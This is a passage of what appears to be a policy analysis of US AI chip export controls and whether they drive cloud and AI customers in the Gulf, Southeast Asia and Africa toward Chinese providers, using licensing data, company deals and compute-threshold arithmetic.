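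US rules may also have encouraged Chinese companies to build abroad for their own use. Ma quotes Chen Jing, a researcher at a Chinese technology think tank, who attributes the expansion partly to the need to secure computing power and electricity. If a Chinese company expands in Malaysia to use Nvidia chips it can't buy at home, US export controls are part of the reason, even if no local customer has left Amazon or Microsoft.

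### The reasons that companies give

Chinese providers and the analysts who follow them mostly attribute the growth to price, data-location rules and Chinese clients moving abroad. In *Chinese Cloud Firms Ride AI Wave to Fast Track Global Expansion* (Chen and Li, 2025), Dai Kun of the research firm Forrester says that Chinese providers offer more flexible pricing than their rivals. Chen Jing considers low cost the main attraction in Southeast Asia. Low prices would attract customers under any US policy, though US rules could strengthen the effect if they made American services more expensive.

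Woollacott presents Alibaba's latest expansion as a response to customers who need to keep their data in their own country or region. Alibaba itself talks about bringing computing power closer to customers. Tencent Cloud (2026) gives new AI business and demand for fast responses as its reasons for the Frankfurt zone. A local data center helps with both legal requirements and speed. Data-location rules mean Alibaba needs to be in Germany to serve some German customers, but US and European providers can build data centers there too, so the rules don't explain why those customers would choose Alibaba.

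Following existing clients abroad is a better explanation for why a Chinese provider in particular would win the business. Tencent promotes its Hong Kong operation partly as a way for mainland companies to expand abroad. Dai advised Chinese clouds to start with large Chinese companies that have global potential. Chen Jing thinks the providers are now moving beyond these clients and competing for local ones. If so, 2026 growth is better evidence of local demand than earlier growth was, though neither analyst gives a figure for the split between Chinese and local clients.

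Roy Chua, founder of the research firm AvidThink, offers the clearest support for the opponents. He told Fierce Network that some countries in regions such as the Middle East and Latin America already have concerns about Western export controls and may want an alternative to American AI technology. He also said these regions want affordable computing power, which Chinese companies are happy to provide. Chua doesn't name a customer that switched because of export controls, and the effect of the controls would be hard to separate from the effect of price.

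The reasons that customers and providers give are weak evidence in either direction. A Chinese provider may not want to advertise that its customers are worried about US rules, and a customer who needs American chips next year has good reason not to mention such worries. Customers can also exaggerate their worries to get a better price from Microsoft.

Laws unrelated to chips can also cause distrust of the United States. European customers worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that requires US providers to give the US government data it lawfully requests, wherever they store it. S&P Global reports that towns in Denmark, Germany and France have moved employees from Microsoft products to open-source software such as Linux and LibreOffice, rather than to a Chinese supplier.

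Many customers may do the same with cloud services. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on "sovereign" cloud infrastructure, meant to make customers less dependent on foreign providers, will reach $80 billion in 2026, up 36 percent in a year. It attributes the growth to geopolitical tension and expects 20 percent of current workloads to move from global providers to local ones. Even if only part of that shift happens, local providers could gain far more from distrust of the US government than Alibaba earns outside China.

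## What customers in the Gulf chose

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, cheap energy, and offers from both American and Chinese companies, so they are a good test of whether strict US terms send customers to China. They also faced a rule that BIS enforced, the 2023 license requirement for advanced AI chips. That requirement stayed in force after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Covington's client alert *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). It applied to the main Emirati buyers until July 2026 and still applies to Saudi buyers.

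Microsoft's Brad Smith named both countries in his February 2025 warning (Halligan, 2025, *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*). By late 2026, the leading AI company in each country had committed to American chips. Saudi customers had also signed up with Chinese clouds and AI developers, but there is no known case of a Gulf buyer giving up an American chip order for a Chinese one.

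### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. US officials worried about its Chinese ties, which included Huawei equipment and shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both the US and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings.

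In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The law firm Steptoe says the Biden administration made G42's chip deals that year conditional on new security measures and fewer partnerships with Chinese technology firms.

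The best-documented switch in the Gulf went from Chinese suppliers to American ones, while strict US terms were in force. G42 wanted far more computing power than Huawei could offer, so it had a lot to lose by refusing the US terms. Its promises didn't bind other Emirati customers. A retailer in Dubai could still use Alibaba Cloud, and both Gulf countries still relied on telecoms networks built by Huawei and other Chinese firms, according to Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025).

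### The May 2025 agreements and the licenses that followed

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 would lead the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 builds the first cluster, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

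Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company, Humain, that same month. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* describes plans for Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, to supply the two countries with hundreds of thousands of chips. In November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 chips from Nvidia alone (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

The licenses were much smaller. Hours after Humain's announcement, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for each company. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The exact conditions are not public because export licenses are confidential. G42 said it would run the chips under a compliance system that the Commerce Department had approved. It also said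 it would match everything it built in the UAE with an equivalent in the United States (Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*), which few customers could afford to do.

If a GB300 counts for the same 40,000 TPP as the older GB200, each approval came to:

35,000 × 40,000 = 1.4 billion TPP, or about 89,000 H100-equivalents

That is nearly 1.8 times the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country. Steptoe wrote in May 2025 that the rule would have barred the orders Trump was about to announce for G42 and Humain. This is true of Humain's full plan for 600,000 chips, which would come to 24 billion TPP, almost five times the rule's 2027 ceiling for a company with national status. But the approvals of November 2025 would have fit under the ceiling for such a company at the end of 2025, about 100,000 H100s. If the Commerce Department counted each GB300 as two processors,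 they would still have fit by the end of 2026. So the first large licenses allowed G42 and Humain roughly what the abandoned rule could have allowed them if BIS had granted them national status.

American companies in the UAE got chips sooner than G42 did. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there under Biden-era licenses. In September it had received licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. An Emirati customer could rent that capacity while G42 waited for its own.

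In July 2026, BIS went further for the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips there without a license:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies in general.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027. After that they must have become US companies or get BIS's approval again.
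- Eight American companies, which Covington lists as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license or individual approval, and BIS kept its restrictions on users with Chinese parent companies. The UAE's national AI company would have to become a US company to keep its place on the list automatically.

BIS expects the change to eliminate about 50 license applications a year and save 25 hours of paperwork, or $950. Avoiding the wait for approval matters far more. Microsoft and OpenAI had waited months for the special licenses they needed for their Emirati data centers, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

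### What was running by late 2026

| Company | Announced plan | US approval | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 1 GW Stargate cluster on a 5 GW campus | 35,000 GB300s; license-free since July 2026 | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | 35,000 GB300s | AMD systems running; 27,000 Nvidia chips planned |

In January 2026, G42 expected its first chips within months. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has customers using AMD's MI355X chips. Humain's latest Nvidia program covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027.

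An unnamed American company will use 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Counting all the chips in Saudi Arabia as Saudi demand would therefore overstate how much American technology local customers have chosen.

War has also disrupted the projects. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE began replacing the Abu Dhabi campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Iranian drones had already damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, according to ServerNews. If an Emirati bank leaves Amazon now, it may be because the bank fears another attack rather than because of US export rules.

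### The Chinese clouds and their customers

Chinese cloud providers entered the Gulf before the US restricted chip exports to the region. Alibaba Cloud opened in Dubai in 2016 and formed a Saudi joint venture with the telecoms operator stc in 2022. Huawei Cloud opened its Riyadh region in September 2023, a month before BIS published the license requirement for the Gulf. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes nearly a decade of Chinese data centers and telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. Much of that infrastructure kept running after some Gulf AI companies turned to American partners.

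Tencent came later, with a plan to invest more than $150 million over several years in Saudi infrastructure, including its first Middle Eastern data center (Fan, *Cloud firms expand overseas footprint*, 2025). For comparison, 35,000 Nvidia GB300s would cost about $1.4 billion at $40,000 each. In September 2026, Tencent Cloud got a Saudi license to serve government and financial clients, and BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business, announced that it would build in Riyadh with the telecoms operator Mobily (Semafor, *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Because BytePlus has a Chinese parent, it would need a US license to bring advanced Nvidia chips to Riyadh.

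The license should help Tencent win local customers such as ministries and banks, not only Chinese companies abroad. But few Gulf customers of the Chinese clouds are publicly known, and it isn't clear that those customers moved away from an American provider. *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows* (Chang) reports that NHC Innovation, a Saudi company, signed an agreement with ByteDance to develop AI plans. Saudi Arabia signed $507 million of agreements with Chinese partners on the same trip, but these were for housing and construction, so the total is weak evidence of cloud spending.

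Humain commissioned an Arabic language model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). An American developer could have been hired instead, so this may well be a case of a customer choosing a Chinese model provider over an American one. Humain seems more likely to have chosen MiniMax for its price, or its willingness to build a model Humain could offer as its own, than because of chip restrictions. Humain already had American chips and a license for more.

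ServerNews reports that Huawei tried to sell its chips to the UAE. Its 2025 offers in the region led to no confirmed export, and would have supplied less than 1 percent of the computing power that Washington approved for G42 that November. It isn't clear whether Gulf buyers turned Huawei down because of US pressure, poor performance or the small quantity, any of which would have been enough.

Qatar adds little evidence on whether US rules push customers toward Chinese providers. It has Chinese-built infrastructure, but Ooredoo, its main telecoms operator, agreed in 2024 to put Nvidia chips in its data centers in Qatar and several other countries.

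### Replacement, second supplier or bargaining tool

A Gulf buyer could use a Chinese supplier in three ways, and each should leave different evidence:

- As a replacement. The buyer would cancel or shrink an American order and move the same work to Chinese chips or clouds.
- As a second supplier. The Chinese company would get separate work and keep it after US terms eased.
- As a bargaining tool. The buyer would pursue a Chinese offer while waiting for a US license and drop it once the license came through. US officials would have to know about the offer and improve their terms because of it.

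So far, no Gulf customer appears to have replaced American providers with Chinese ones. Saudi Arabia seems to be adding Chinese providers alongside American ones. Its big cloud and model deals with Chinese companies in September 2026 came ten months after Humain's chip approval and covered things the approval didn't provide. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) also describes the country as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. A broader reason, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), is that Gulf states' economic ties with China make them less willing to side with the United States except on core security matters, such as buying weapons.

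Saudi Arabia still lacks the UAE's license-free access, though, so its deals with Chinese providers could be meant to press Washington for it. If Saudi ministries keep signing with Tencent after the country gets similar access, that would suggest they want a second supplier. If the Chinese deals stop at that point, they were probably a bargaining tool.

Gulf investors also put money into Chinese AI companies. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $65 million into MiniMax, a stake worth more than $400 million by March 2026, according to Arab News' *Middle Eastern funds reap record gains from Chinese AI companies* (2026). The investment lets Abu Dhabi profit if Chinese AI does well, but it doesn't move any computing work to China.

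Bargaining is easiest to see in the UAE. G42's Chinese ties were valuable in negotiations because G42 could give them up. A threat to buy Huawei chips would have been hard to believe when Huawei had so few to sell, but it didn't have to be very believable to work. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the May 2025 agreements by arguing that refusing to sell would push the Gulf toward China. This argument from opponents of the US rules helped justify better terms for Gulf buyers, whether or not those buyers ever considered switching to Chinese suppliers.

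By July 2026, the US government was giving other reasons. BIS's rule cites the UAE's help in the US military campaign against Iran, its export controls, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. ServerNews also mentions an agreement by investors from the region, including the UAE, to put $500 million into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company from which Trump has earned income. With several possible reasons, it is impossible to tell how much the Chinese alternative contributed.

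Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule can fairly reply that Gulf buyers stayed with American suppliers because Washington gave in. The caps lasted only four months, and the UAE was lobbying for change. That February, Combs reported in *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions* that the UAE's business council with the United States had encouraged members to comment on AI policy. Buyers who expect better terms have good reason to wait. Gulf buyers put up with slow licensing and intrusive conditions for well over two years while American supply was large and Chinese supply was tiny, but that doesn't show what they would have done under caps they believed to be permanent.

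### The armed-drone precedent

Gulf states have bought from China before when the US refused to sell. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among the United States and other countries since 1987, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The US put its Reaper drone in that category and for years would not sell armed drones to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It offered the UAE an unarmed version of the older Predator instead. China, which is not a member, sold Wing Loong drones to both countries and CH-4 drones to Saudi Arabia, for a fraction of the Reaper's price. Both countries used Chinese drones in the war in Yemen.

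The UAE bought a Chinese armed drone in place of an American one, which shows that the opponents' argument can be right about Gulf buyers. But the UAE could not get the American drone on any terms, so it gave up nothing by buying the Chinese one. A chip buyer has more to lose, because G42 would have put its Nvidia supply at risk if it had filled a data center with Huawei Ascend chips.

Fighter jets are a closer parallel to a sale with conditions. In 2020, the Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE F-35s and 18 armed Reaper drones. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, citing cost and restrictions on how it could operate the jets, and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France the same month. US officials were also worried about Huawei equipment in Emirati phone networks. A Gulf government will therefore sometimes reject American terms it finds too intrusive. The parallel is limited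 because AI developers have no French equivalent of Nvidia.

The other big difference between drones and chips is the quantity buyers need. A few dozen drones are enough to equip an air force, and China could export that many without running short itself. Humain's 600,000 chips would be equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, or 1.7 times Huawei's likely total AI chip output in 2026.

The precedent fits small orders much better. If Washington flatly refused to let a Gulf ministry buy the few hundred chips it wanted for running an existing model, Huawei could probably supply them, and the ministry would have as little to lose as the air forces did.

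## What customers in Southeast Asia chose

Chinese companies compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for local cloud customers in Southeast Asia, and they also rent large amounts of American computing power in the region's data centers. Strict US terms can help them as competitors but hurt them as renters. Since November 19, 2026, companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand without a US parent have needed a license for advanced AI chips, so the region is now the main test of the argument that such terms push customers toward China.

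### Where the providers stand

Alibaba opened data centers in three of the four countries years before Amazon did:

| Country | Alibaba Cloud opened | Amazon opened |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2015 | 2010 |
| Malaysia | 2017 | 2024 |
| Indonesia | 2018 | 2021 |
| Thailand | 2022 | 2025 |

All four Alibaba openings came before the first broad US controls on AI chips in October 2022. This early start probably explains much of Alibaba's second place in the Malaysian and Indonesian markets.

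The other providers include both Chinese and US companies. Huawei Cloud opened in Thailand in 2018 and Indonesia in 2022, and Tencent Cloud opened in Indonesia in 2021. Google has regions in Singapore and Jakarta. Microsoft opened its first Malaysian and Indonesian regions in late May 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

US and Chinese providers both have well-known customers in Southeast Asia. Grab, the Singaporean ride-hailing and delivery company, named Amazon its preferred cloud provider in December 2024. The Malaysian oil company Petronas works with Microsoft, and the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat works with Google. Thailand's weather service has worked with Huawei on AI forecasting.

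GoTo, Grab's Indonesian rival, is the clearest example of a customer in the region switching to Chinese providers. Its ride-hailing arm, Gojek, had been a prominent Google Cloud customer. In September 2024, GoTo signed a five-year agreement to move to Alibaba Cloud, and it later moved other systems to Tencent Cloud. The Alibaba agreement came four months before the AI Diffusion Rule, whose opponents warned that it would cause this kind of switch. GoTo was losing money and wanted to cut costs, and Alibaba was one of its shareholders. A ride-hailing app also runs mostly on ordinary servers, which the US chip rules don't restrict.

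A second shift involved an AI model rather than a cloud provider. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, develops Sea-Lion, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. It had built earlier versions on open-weight models from Google and Meta, but in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's ability in Southeast Asian languages is a more likely reason for the choice than export rules, which didn't stop anyone in Singapore from downloading the American models.

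### Chinese companies as tenants

Many of the region's newest data centers are in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power, and developers went to Johor instead. ByteDance became one of Johor's biggest data center tenants. In 2024, Malaysia's trade minister said ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub in Malaysia.

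Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which allowed American computing power to serve Chinese demand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, would use. Indosat was also a Google customer at the time.

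Such rentals differ from chip diversion, in which the chips themselves reach a prohibited user. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of diversion, which it denies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. YTL has denied giving Chinese customers such access.

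### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers on a national scale. Teo said there would be 3,000 units by 2026, running a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the announcement as proof that a complete Chinese AI stack had arrived abroad.

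Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. The trade ministry then said the project belonged to a private company, Skyvast, and that the government had not developed or endorsed it. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Malaysia had a lot to lose from the announcement. Six days earlier, BIS had warned companies around the world about using Ascend chips. Malaysia was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs, and its data center industry depended on Nvidia. The quick retraction suggests that being seen to choose Huawei was politically damaging. But Teo may simply have overstated a private company's plan, in which case the government had no decision to reverse.

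Either way, the episode is weak evidence about the effect of quantity caps, because BIS had already announced that it would not enforce them and the project was small. If the 3,000 units were single 910C chips, they would have provided the computing power of about 2,400 H100s, or 5 percent of the cap for Malaysia.

By September 2026 the Malaysian government was again openly considering Huawei's 910C, this time for its own $494 million AI project, despite the earlier political consequences and another US warning. This project is better evidence of what Malaysia wants, because it has a public budget and the government is the buyer. But Malaysia was considering Huawei two months before the new US license requirement, so the requirement can't have prompted its initial interest.

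### The rule of November 19, 2026

The BIS rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also contains two new license requirements that affect data centers in Malaysia. One depends on where the chips go, and the other on who uses them.

Shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Exporters must file monthly reports on exempt shipments, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

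Anywhere in the world, a supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide license applications case by case. Indirect access also counts, so a data center can't avoid the requirement by renting to a middleman.

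"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100 and 40,000 for a GB200, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 GB200s

The threshold, equivalent to 760 H100s, is less than half of what one buyer could have imported each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. That many H100s would cost about $18 million at the price implied by the rule's small-order limit. Indosat's 2,300 chips total 92 million TPP, almost eight times the threshold, if they count for as much as GB200s.

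A Chinese company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 below the threshold, but slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same TPP. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. On 760 such chips, it would take about five months, assuming it ran as efficiently. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did.

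A company might try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one. Unlinked rentals could still run chatbots, which doesn't require distant chips to work together, but would be much less useful for training a large model.

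The customer requirement also applies if a data center's use changes later. An operator in Thailand that imports chips for a local bank and then rents them to Tencent would need a license once Tencent's use passed the threshold. The same would be true of an operator that wasn't the original importer. Data centers that were already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

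BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips in Johor for TikTok's video feed, but would need a license to rent more than 760 H100s there to train its AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, so data center operators may find it hard to prove which one a tenant is doing.

Operators may also have trouble getting questions answered. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it didn't write.

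### Effects in opposite directions

The rule changes the position of four kinds of company, and only some of the changes favor Chinese suppliers:

| Company | What changes | Likely effect on local customers |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud in Malaysia | No country license, if the exporter reports | More likely to rent from a US provider |
| Local operator with local customers | Needs a license for new chips | Moves to a US cloud, waits, or considers Huawei |
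| Local operator with Chinese tenants | Also needs a license to keep its large Chinese tenants | May get cheaper capacity if the tenants leave |
| Chinese cloud that rents Nvidia chips | Its supplier needs a license above the threshold | Fewer or slower AI services from Chinese clouds |

US cloud providers gain the most, because they don't need the licenses that their local rivals do. Local companies in each of the four countries rent out Nvidia chips, including YTL in Malaysia, Singtel in Singapore, Indosat in Indonesia and Siam AI in Thailand. A bank that would have rented from one of them may now rent from Google. That would be a shift from local to American providers, which doesn't follow from the opponents' argument.

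The advantage for US clouds is limited because their exclusion covers only the country requirement. Google, for example, would still need a license to put chips in a Malaysian data center if it knew it would rent more than 760 H100s there to ByteDance. A US cloud with large Chinese customers in the region could therefore lose business too.

Local operators face delays on new chips and may lose the Chinese tenants who pay for the chips they already have. An operator with an empty data hall and a bank loan to repay has more reason to approach Huawei than it did in October. But Huawei's best chips are scarce, and installing them could make a US license harder to get. The operator could also rent its idle Nvidia chips to Malaysian companies at a discount, which would make Chinese suppliers less attractive while the discount lasted.

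The rule could make Chinese AI services in Southeast Asia worse just when local customers had more reason to look for an alternative. When Alibaba runs an AI service for a Malaysian retailer on rented Nvidia chips, the final user is Malaysian, but the company renting the chips is Chinese, so the chips appear to count toward the threshold. Alibaba would have to stay under it, hope that its supplier gets a license, or use Chinese chips.

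Huawei Cloud is the exception because it can offer its own chips. The rule may have improved the prospects of its overseas Ascend 950 service by weakening Alibaba and the local operators, though it did not prompt Huawei to launch the service overseas.

### First reactions

Malaysia's government chose to comply with the US rules. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should follow them and that they would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari also said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing process and the treatment of services to third parties, which suggests the rules were still unclear on those points. He had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls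 for more guidance and support for companies.

The next week, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Within a day, Malaysia told data center operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services, Tan reports. This response fits with Malaysia's retreat from Huawei in May 2025 better than it fits the prediction that US pressure would drive the country toward China.

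*Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore had about 38 billion each. These country figures must include other industries, because they add up to more than the data center and cloud total. They still show that Malaysia has reasons to keep both Washington and Beijing satisfied, and that it has somewhat more money at stake with Washington.

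Investors reacted badly at first, and shares in MN Holdings, which builds power infrastructure for data centers, fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The drop reflects how much construction investors expected rather than which cloud Malaysian customers would use.

Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not left. He expected that projects would struggle to get funding if they depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the US rules. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

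That estimate is weaker than it sounds. The former manager, whom Mustaffa doesn't name, also said that operators may have reserved half of this capacity for Chinese clients. Losing half would then mean losing nearly every Chinese client, although BIS may grant some licenses and has exempted recommender systems. He added that operators sign up for more electricity than they are sure to need, because the possible profit is larger than the penalty for not using it, so some of the capacity might never have been built. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, but only 55 were operating in November.

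John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing a loophole. His statement covers Chinese companies' access to chips but not Malaysian or Indonesian customers.

### How to measure the rule's effect

Unlike the caps that BIS never enforced, the new rule makes a real test possible, since the country requirement applies to five countries and not to otherwise similar ones. Researchers could compare how much customers' choices change in each group, a method called difference-in-differences:

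Effect of the rule = change in the affected countries − change in the comparison countries

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese providers win 10 percent of new AI cloud contracts from Malaysian companies in the year before the rule and 16 percent in the year after. In the Philippines, which doesn't face the country requirement, the Chinese providers' share rises from 8 to 12 percent. Malaysia's increase is 6 percentage points and the Philippines' is 4, so the estimated effect of the rule is 2 points. Looking only at Malaysia would give an estimate of 6 points, three times as large.

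The comparison works only if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is doubtful. BIS picked the five countries because of their diversion risk, so they were already unusual. The Philippines has a much smaller data center industry than Malaysia. Vietnam is a poor substitute because the 2023 license requirement already covered it. Mexico and Chile could serve as comparisons for Brazil, but their links with the United States differ from Brazil's.

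Developers might also move projects from Johor to the Philippines or India. Those countries would then grow because of the rule, and comparing Malaysia with them would overstate the damage to Malaysia. The customer requirement applies worldwide, so it affects the comparison countries too. Difference-in-differences therefore can't isolate the effect of that half of the rule, which may matter more than the other half.

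Comparisons within a single country would help with some of these problems:

- **AI and ordinary cloud services.** The rule doesn't restrict ordinary servers. If Alibaba gained Malaysian customers equally fast in both, price or marketing would be a better explanation than the rule.
- **Operators with and without Chinese tenants.** Both kinds need licenses for new chips in Malaysia, but only the first can lose its tenants. If only that group turned to Huawei, lost rent would be the likely reason.
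- **Local operators and US clouds.** If customers leave YTL for Google, the rule has moved them between suppliers of American chips. If they leave YTL for Huawei Cloud, the opponents have a point.

Starting a study on November 19 would also be a problem, because it would count some of the earlier damage as normal conditions. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers. The Megaspeed investigation had already alarmed lenders by then. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the industry was also facing questions about financing and returns. Companies had also had a long time to prepare, since news of a draft US rule for Malaysia and Thailand came out in July 2025.

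At almost the same time, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, and Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to four of the five countries. If an Indonesian operator can't get chips in December, the cause may be Nvidia's caution rather than a refused license. Congress could add more restrictions through the annual defense bill, according to Wen.

By early December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks. Existing data centers had until February to get licenses for their Chinese tenants, and BIS was accepting comments until January 19, so it could still change the threshold. Customers usually sign cloud contracts for a year or more, and new data centers take longer than that to build. The first useful data will probably come from BIS's licensing decisions and cloud companies' results for the first half of 2027. It will take at least another year to learn whether customers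 moved to Chinese providers and stayed there.

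## What customers in Africa chose

Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), and few African customers have budgets like those in the Gulf. Chinese companies have won government data center projects in Africa, often with cheap state loans, while the biggest AI chip projects use Nvidia hardware. US chip rules explain little of this in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, where BIS never enforced a license requirement on ordinary buyers. Egypt is the exception, because the 2023 license requirement that covered the Gulf states also applied there. None of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 is in Africa, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

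### Where the clouds are

By the end of 2024, four US companies and one Chinese company had opened their own cloud regions in Africa:

| Provider | Location | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Johannesburg and Cape Town | March 2019 |
| Huawei Cloud | Johannesburg | March 2019 |
| Amazon | Cape Town | April 2020 |
| Oracle | Johannesburg | January 2022 |
| Google | Johannesburg | January 2024 |
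| Huawei Cloud | Cairo | May 2024 |

Alibaba reached South African customers through BCX, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Telkom. BCX has sold a cloud built on Alibaba's technology since 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal had no full cloud region from any of these companies, though Amazon ran a smaller site in Lagos. A bank in Nairobi had to use a data center in another country whether it chose Microsoft or Huawei.

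South Africa is the best place to study customers' choices because they can get both American and Chinese clouds locally. The providers don't publish their shares of that market, but Microsoft expects to grow there. In April 2026 it announced a $329 million expansion, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

In Nigeria, the exchange rate has probably done more than any export rule to discourage customers from using American clouds. The naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in mid-2023 to about 1,500 at the end of 2024, so a $1,000 monthly bill rose from about 460,000 naira to 1.5 million. Some Nigerian startups moved from US providers to local clouds that charge in naira, rather than to Chinese providers.

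### Chinese loans for government data centers

Huawei's best-known government projects in these countries came with Chinese finance:

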